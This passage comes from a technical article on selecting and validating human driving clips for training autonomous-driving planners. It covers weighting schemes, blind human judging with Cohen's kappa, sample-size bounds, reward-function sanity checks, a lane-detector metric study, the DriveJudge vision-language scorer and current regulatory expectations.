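A developer can keep doubtful clips but give them less influence. In the training loss, each clip $i$ gets a weight $w_i$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i)$$

Deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A reduced weight above zero preserves some coverage, but it helps only if the metric can distinguish good from bad driving in similar situations. In the earlier invented example, cut-ins made up 70% of the lane changes into short gaps. If the developer gives all of these lane changes a tenth of the normal weight because their headways are short, cut-ins still make up 70% of their total weight.

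Chen and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to demonstrations the policy already imitates well, though demonstrations that are easy to imitate aren't necessarily reliable. The method helped in a peg-insertion task but not in the square nut task, where the success rate was 79.2% with weights and 79.9% without.

Another option is to label the quality of each clip and give the planner that label as an extra input. During training, the planner learns what drivers did in clips labelled good and in clips labelled bad. When the planner is driving, the developer always sets the label to good. The bad clips can still teach the planner what roads and traffic look like, without defining how it should drive.

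In the square-nut task, Chen and colleagues tried a version of this in which the label recorded whether an attempt had succeeded. It reached 87.1%, better than the unfiltered policy but worse than Demo-SCORE's 94.4%. The test is only partly relevant, because all the human demonstrations carried the same label and the failures came from the robot's own attempts. Wrong labels would still be a problem in driving. If a jerk metric labels the smooth cut-ins "good", the planner will produce them when it is given that label.

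Bad examples can also show a planner what to avoid. Ordinary imitation can't use them well, because an example of a wrong lane change doesn't show whether the planner should wait, speed up or take the next gap. A planner that compares several possible paths can use them, because it only has to give the bad path a low score.

In *ChauffeurNet* (2019), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale added altered versions of recorded drives to the training data so that the planner would also encounter mistakes and recoveries, which good drivers rarely record. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that scores paths. It shifts the human driver's path sideways and along the road in graded steps, then labels each version with the NAVSIM benchmark's own simulation. Training the scoring model on these examples improved both NAVSIM scores without changing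 the planner that proposed the paths. Most of the gain came from the safety terms that act as gates.

Rao and colleagues, who trained the planner DriveSTA on generated paths, also kept scenes that a filter might discard. If the search found no acceptable new path, they left the scene in the training set with the human path and the scores of other candidates. The planner can learn from those scores that the human's choice was poor.

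Both methods still depend on the metric that supplies the labels. PDMS does not measure the gap to the car behind, so a developer who wants to use the six-metre cut-in as a bad example needs a label from a person or from a metric that measures that gap.

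## How can a data selection be validated?

To validate a selection, a developer compares the filter's decisions with careful human judgement, then checks whether a planner trained on the selected clips drives better. Both checks are necessary because a filter that is good at finding bad clips doesn't always produce a better planner. The human judgement should come before the developer sees any scores, because a developer who sees them first can easily end up defining good driving as driving that scores well.

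### Writing the definition first

The developer should write down what counts as a bad lane change before choosing a metric. For motorways, she might call a lane change bad if the driver enters a prohibited lane, lingers on the lane line for no reason, or leaves less than a second of headway to a following car whose driver hasn't made room. She might add that a sharp swerve is acceptable if it avoids an obstacle and the new lane is clear.

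A speed trace doesn't show whether the lane was legal or the driver behind made room. Writing these conditions into the definition is still useful, because any condition that no metric measures is then a known gap in the filter. A developer who writes the definition afterwards may leave such conditions out.

A few people should apply the definition to perhaps 50 clips, and the developer should rewrite any part they interpret differently. She then finalizes the wording and tests the filter on other clips, because she has fitted the wording to those 50.

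Judges can agree with each other even when the written definition they follow is wrong. Some Tesla labellers, for example, reported being told to ignore certain road signs. Judges given that instruction will still agree about which turns are illegal, even if they miss turns that those signs prohibit.

### Judging clips without seeing the score

At least two people should judge each clip independently, without knowing its score or whether the filter kept it. A judge who knows that the time-to-collision (TTC) test found no danger is more likely to overlook a short gap. Judges also need the rear view and several seconds of footage before and after the lane change.

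*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to say yes or no to whether the driving followed reasonable practices in the context of the scene, and to give a brief reason. The reasons are useful because two annotators can reject the same clip for different faults. Adding "can't tell" as a third answer would reduce guessing.

The developer then measures how well the judges agree. Raw agreement looks high whenever bad clips are rare. Suppose two judges watch 1,000 clips and each marks 50 as bad, but only 20 of those are the same clips. They agree on 94% of the clips overall, but on only a quarter of the 80 clips that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

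$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o = 0.94$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e = 0.905$ is the agreement they would reach if each marked 5% of the clips at random. Kappa is therefore 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

If the judges read the definition differently, the developer can clarify it. If they disagree about whether assertive merging is acceptable, clearer wording won't help, and she should report a range. For example, if both judges reject two clips in a sample of 300 and only one judge rejects another six, the share of bad clips in the sample is 0.7% by one judge's standard and 2.7% by the other's.

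### How many clips to watch

If a share $p$ of the kept clips is bad, the chance that $n$ independent random clips include no bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the judges find no bad clips in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the rate of bad clips is therefore about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 with no bad clips. At 30 seconds per clip, each judge needs 2.5 hours to review the smaller sample and 25 hours to review the larger one. If the judges find one bad clip in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Even a 0.1% bound allows up to 1,000 bad clips in a selection of a million.

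In the earlier invented archive, the filter kept 8,650 lane changes, of which 1.2% were bad. A random sample of 300 would contain no bad clips only about 3% of the time, so the developer would probably notice the problem. After she added the headway rule, the rate fell to about 0.15%, and a sample of 300 would contain no bad clips about 65% of the time. Finding none in the sample would then be weak evidence that none remain in the selection.

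The formula also assumes that the judges never make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the bad clips, finding none in a sample of 300 only bounds the true rate of bad clips at about 1.25%. False alarms are a bigger problem when bad clips are very rare. If judges wrongly reject 1% of good clips, they will reject about 30 good ones in a sample of 3,000, even if only three are bad. Someone therefore has to review every rejected clip again.

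Clips from the same driver are not independent, because a driver who cuts in once probably does it regularly. If each driver contributes $m$ clips and $\rho$ is the correlation between clips from the same driver, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent clips. With 300 clips from 30 drivers and a correlation of 0.3, $n_{eff}$ is 81, and a clean sample bounds the rate at only about 3.6%. If every driver always behaves the same way, the 300 clips are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Clips from the same junction or traffic jam cause the same problem.

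The developer can largely avoid this by taking one clip from each of 300 drivers. She should make each driver's chance of selection proportional to the number of kept clips they contributed. Otherwise people who drive very little will count as much as people who contributed much of the training set.

### Choosing which clips to watch

With simple random sampling, the judges spend most of their time watching lane changes with plenty of room. A random sample of 435 kept clips from the invented archive would contain about five smooth cut-ins. Suppose the developer instead measures the headway of the car behind, which the original filter doesn't use, and finds 135 kept clips with a short gap. The judges watch all 135 and find the 95 smooth cut-ins. They also watch 300 of the other 8,515 kept clips, which brings the total to 435 again, and find nothing wrong.

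Of the clips they watched, 22% were bad, but that is not the rate in the selection, because they deliberately looked where bad clips were likely. The developer has to weight each group by its size:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\frac{b_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of kept clips in group $h$, $n_h$ is how many of them the judges watched, $b_h$ is how many of those were bad, and $N$ is the total number of kept clips. The estimate is 1.1%. The judges found no bad clips in the sample of 300, but the other 8,515 could contain up to about 85, so the upper bound for the whole selection is about 2.1%.

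The judges should also watch rejected clips. The invented filter rejected 1,350 lane changes, of which 950 were good. A random sample of 100 rejected clips would contain about 70 good ones, which would put the true share of good clips among those rejected between roughly 60% and 80%. Watching the sample also shows which kinds of driving the filter removes, such as recoveries or yielding in heavy traffic.

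A developer can check each threshold by sampling clips on both sides of it. If her TTC threshold is three seconds, she might compare clips with a TTC of 2.5 to 3 seconds with clips at 3 to 3.5. If many clips just above the threshold are bad, it is too lenient, and if most clips just below it are good, it is too strict. If the share of bad clips hardly changes between two and five seconds, moving the threshold within that range won't help.

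Samples taken near a TTC threshold never include smooth cut-ins, because a smooth cut-in has no finite TTC. The developer therefore also needs samples from situations that are risky by some other standard, such as dense traffic or clips in which the car behind disappears from the tracking data.

### Testing the metric on chosen examples

A developer can estimate how often a filter fails on a particular archive by checking a random sample from it. Deliberately chosen examples are better for finding out why the filter fails, and the developer can use them before paying anyone to watch thousands of clips.

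*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions, the formulas that reinforcement learning is designed to maximise, and notes that the ideas also apply to performance metrics. The table adapts the checks to the invented filter, which sets limits on TTC, lateral acceleration and lateral jerk.

| Check | Question for a lane-change filter | Answer for the invented filter |
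|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it favour a style of driving over a good outcome? | Yes, the steering limits favour smoothness even when a swerve is safer |
| Preference order | Does it rank clear-cut pairs as people do? | No, it keeps the nine-metre cut-in and discards the swerve around debris |
| Risk tolerance | Can good marks elsewhere make up for danger? | No, a clip must pass every limit |
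| Loopholes | Does a bad clip do as well as a corrected version? | Yes, the cut-in still passes when the car behind is 40 metres back |
| Missing attributes | Which parts of the definition does it not measure? | Headway behind, legality, signalling and the reason for the move |
| Redundant attributes | Do two metrics measure the same thing? | Largely, since the jerk limit adds nothing for S-shaped paths |
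| Trial and error | Did the developer tune it until one planner drove well? | Only the developer's records can show this |
| Incomplete description | Could someone else rebuild it? | Not without the smoothing, the time window and the choice of other vehicle |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a problem with the reward function, and failing any of the other four as a warning.

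"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applied sanity checks for reward functions to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher value to the crash.

The risk-tolerance check uses the chance of success $p$ at which a reward function is indifferent between staying parked and driving:

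$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 9.5. Then $p$ is about 0.905, so the function scores driving above staying parked even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. By a rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine published functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver has. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

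The invented filter passes this check because it applies each limit separately, but a filter on average scores might not. Suppose a developer selects drivers whose PDMS, the composite NAVSIM score, averages at least 0.90. A clip with a collision scores zero, but a driver who normally scores 0.92 would still pass if she caused a collision in one clip out of 60.

All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward function until the planner behaved well. A developer who adjusts a filter this way may fit it to one planner and one set of tests. Knox and colleagues accept changes when the designer has learned something about the task itself from watching the planner. For a filter, that would mean changing the written definition before changing the filter itself.

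A filter that passes all eight checks can still have a high error rate, because the developer chooses the examples and can only test for faults she has thought of.

**Planted clips.** The developer can add clips that she knows are bad and count how many the filter keeps. Stunt drivers could record cut-ins on a closed track, or she could edit real recordings so that the car behind is closer. If the filter rejects all 60 planted cut-ins, it probably misses fewer than 5% of cut-ins of that kind. The clips should go through the same tracking and smoothing as ordinary recordings, because clean simulated positions would make the filter look better than it is. She can also use planted clips to measure how many known faults the judges overlook. She has to remove all planted clips before training.

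**Matched pairs** are clips that are identical except for one behaviour, such as the gap to the car behind or the moment the indicator comes on. If both clips get the same score, the metric doesn't respond to that behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar way to find loopholes, which is to take a path with undesirable behaviour, change it just enough to remove the fault, and compare the values of the two paths. Zhu and colleagues used matched paths to show that PDMS doesn't depend on driving direction. Pairs can also test whether a metric responds to context, for example by keeping a swerve the same but removing the debris it avoids. They don't show how often a fault occurs in real driving.

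**A second measure outside the filter.** The developer can leave one measure out of the filter and compare its values in the selected clips with those in a random sample. For the invented filter, she could use the headway of the car behind. The share of clips with a short headway would be hardly lower than in the random sample, so she would know that something is wrong. DRAC would be a poor choice because it misses the same cut-ins as TTC. The braking force of the driver behind is a more independent measure, but drivers in the Nashville study often tolerated short gaps without braking much. If the developer adds the second measure to the filter, she needs a new one for the outside check.

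### A metric that chose the wrong lane detector

Lane detection is an older example of why a metric needs checking against the task. A lane detector finds the painted lines in a camera image to help a driving system stay in its lane. After the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge of 2017, researchers usually compared detectors by accuracy, the share of points along a line that were within 20 pixels of the correct position. They also used an F1 score, which combines the share of detected lines that were correct with the share of real lines that were found. A line counted as correct if its accuracy exceeded 85%.

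In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) tested whether these scores predict how well a car stays in its lane. They connected four detectors to the steering controller of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In 100 one-second scenes, they simulated the car's movement and measured how far it drifted from the centre of the lane. They ran each scene both normally and with a road patch designed to mislead the detector. The table gives the results with the patch.

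| Detector | Largest drift | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 0.38 m | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| SCNN | 0.48 m | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| UltraFast | 0.58 m | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| LaneATT | 0.72 m | 0.51 | 0.14 |

PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre, but it ranked third of four detectors on accuracy and last on F1. A developer who chose by either score would have picked SCNN. The detector with the lowest accuracy was also the worst at keeping the car centred.

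In normal scenes, the car drifted by about the same amount with all four detectors, between 0.18 and 0.21 metres. PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for the others, but this difference hardly affected the driving.

The scores were misleading partly because they count every point equally, although errors close to the car matter more for steering. A car can also steer well when the detected line is outside the 20-pixel limit, as long as it is parallel to the real one. Sato and Chen tried other pixel limits and F1 thresholds, but SCNN still had the highest accuracy.

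A good score should correlate negatively with drift, because less drift is better. So the strong negative correlations in normal scenes, which Sato and Chen also cite as evidence against the scores, don't count against them. The wrong ranking under attack, where the correlations were also mostly close to zero, is stronger evidence. But it comes from only four detectors and artificial attacks, so it doesn't show that accuracy usually ranks detectors wrongly.

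They also designed a measure that takes less computation and simulates the effect of a single camera image on the car's path. Its correlation with the full simulation was between 0.93 and 0.97 under attack, and between 0.38 and 0.93 in normal scenes. A developer can validate a driving metric similarly, by calculating it for a sample of scenes where she has also measured the outcome she cares about. The sample should include difficult scenes, because easy ones may not reveal the differences that matter.

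### Testing the retrained planner

A developer can test whether the selection improves driving by training one planner on the filtered clips and another on a random selection of the same size, with the same number of training steps for both. Without the random selection, she can't tell whether a gain came from the filter, from less repetitive data, or from training longer on each clip.

This comparison would show the flaw in the invented filter. A random selection of 8,650 clips would contain about 87 smooth cut-ins, while the filtered selection has 95. The filter might reduce abrupt lane changes, but the developer has no reason to expect fewer cut-ins.

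She can also make a random selection with the same mix of cities, road types and traffic density as the filtered one. If the planner trained on the filtered selection still does better, the improvement is less likely to come from a change in where the clips were recorded.

The developer then uses closed-loop simulation to test for the behaviour the filter was meant to reduce. She might put the planner behind a slow lorry with a car approaching in the next lane, and vary the gap from 5 to 80 metres and the closing speed from 0 to 30 km/h. She counts a cut-in whenever the planner's lane change meets the written definition of one. She also has to count how often it changes lanes when there is plenty of room, since a planner that never changes lanes would make no cut-ins.

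In simulation, the driver behind the planner's car should sometimes make room and sometimes hold his speed. If he always brakes, the planner can cut in without visible consequence, and if he never reacts, merging in dense traffic may be impossible. Judges should also watch some of the lane changes, because the automated count of cut-ins is itself a proxy.

These tests need large samples. If one planner cuts in during 2% of its lane changes and the other during 1%, the developer needs about 2,300 lane changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Training is also partly random, so a single planner may do well by chance, and even thousands of tests of it can't show that the filter works reliably. The developer should therefore train several planners on each selection.

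If the developer later optimises the planner for a metric, she has to repeat the checks, because her evidence about the metric came from human driving. The optimised planner may drive in ways that people rarely do, as some planners did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. For the new checks, judges can watch the planner's lane changes mixed with human ones, without knowing which is which.

The same applies when the developer changes the smoothing software, adds a camera or moves to another country. She also needs new clips for each round, because if she keeps adjusting the filter after looking at the same 300, she will eventually fit it to them.

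### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can watch far more clips than people can. DriveJudge, from researchers at NVIDIA, uses one to decide which driving rules suit a scene. The model receives four frames, each with a front-camera image and a bird's-eye map of nearby vehicles. It then chooses among seven rules from EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, and ordinary code calculates the result. If a car crosses into the oncoming lane to get around roadworks, for example, the model can switch off the rules on lane keeping and driving direction. The score is

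$$S = \prod_{m \in P}\left(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\right) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the result of rule $m$, from 0 to 1, and $w_m$ is its weight. $g_m$ is 1 if the model applies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The group $P$ contains the rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction, which act as gates, and $A$ contains the rest.

If a clip gets full marks on every rule, $S$ is 1 regardless of which rules the model applies. The model can therefore raise a score by switching off a failed rule, but it can't lower the score for a fault that the rules don't detect. None of the seven rules covers traffic lights or signalling, and in NAVSIM the TTC rule leaves out the car behind. A smooth six-metre cut-in might fail the lane-keeping rule. But the model's instructions include a note that this rule can be too strict during justified lane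 changes, so the model may well switch it off and give the cut-in full marks.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested the model on human labels. They searched a public dataset of more than 300,000 clips for segments where the human driver scored badly on the rules. Annotators labelled 10,732 of these segments, which the team divided into 33,577 two-second windows. The annotators judged the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of the windows.

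This works well for finding false rejects, such as a sensible detour around a stopped lorry, but poorly for finding false accepts, because bad driving that scored well on the rules is much less likely to be in the dataset. Two-second windows also show only part of most lane changes. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

On a test set of 1,083 windows, the larger version of DriveJudge matched the human label 84.0% of the time. Calling every window reasonable would have matched 76.7% of the time, so DriveJudge's gain over that baseline was 7.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4, without special training, also reached 76.7%, but its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. DriveJudge's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for EPDMS, so it is much better at telling reasonable from unreasonable driving than EPDMS, which uses fixed rules.

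The rules limit how accurate the score can become. Even when Sun and colleagues used the human labels to decide which rules to switch off, the score matched the labels on only 93.8% of the data. If every mismatch were bad driving that the rules failed to detect, the rules would miss about 40% of the bad driving in the data.

In another test, DriveJudge had to pick the better of two paths. Its choice matched the label 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic, an earlier model built for this task. The pairs came from DriveCritic's dataset, in which GPT-4 suggested the labels and people checked them. Sun and colleagues first removed pairs with no clear winner, reducing the test set from 1,166 to 862. This makes sense for a benchmark, since a forced choice between two equally good paths is mostly noise, but a developer's archive also contains ambiguous cases. If DriveJudge performed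 at chance on the removed pairs, its accuracy on the full set would be about 74%.

A developer who replaces a TTC filter with a model like DriveJudge still has a proxy metric. She could use the model to choose which clips people should watch first, and keep a random sample to find the faults it misses. But if she selects clips with DriveJudge and then scores the selection with it too, she learns very little from a high score. Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge only in open loop and suggest using it as a training reward in future, which would reward planners for exploiting its errors.

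### What standards and regulators ask for

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), focuses on how the manufacturer manages safety and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

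In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A companion technical regulation takes the same approach. Its draft sets no single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

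The EU's own rules for automated driving similarly require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and they set criteria for assessing the manufacturer's validation results, especially those from simulation (EUR-Lex). In the United States, NHTSA is asking for comments until July 2027 on topics for future guidance, including safety cases and validation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

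None of these summaries mentions an error rate for a training-data filter. Another summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists simulation and monitoring among the topics of the UN's draft guidance, but not training data. The detailed requirements could still cover data. During the drafting, in December 2025, two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a clarification on the use of AI.

Two other documents deal with machine learning more directly. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers training and test datasets. In AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, and check that the data meets them.

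A filter's error rate would be useful evidence under these four headings, though none of them mentions it. False accepts affect the data's relevance to good driving. False rejects affect completeness and balance if the filter mostly discards clips from heavy rain or dense traffic. A developer who puts such a rate in a safety case should also give the written definition, the judges' agreement and the number of drivers in the sample. A 1% bound from 300 drivers is much stronger evidence than the same bound from 300 clips that came from 30 drivers.
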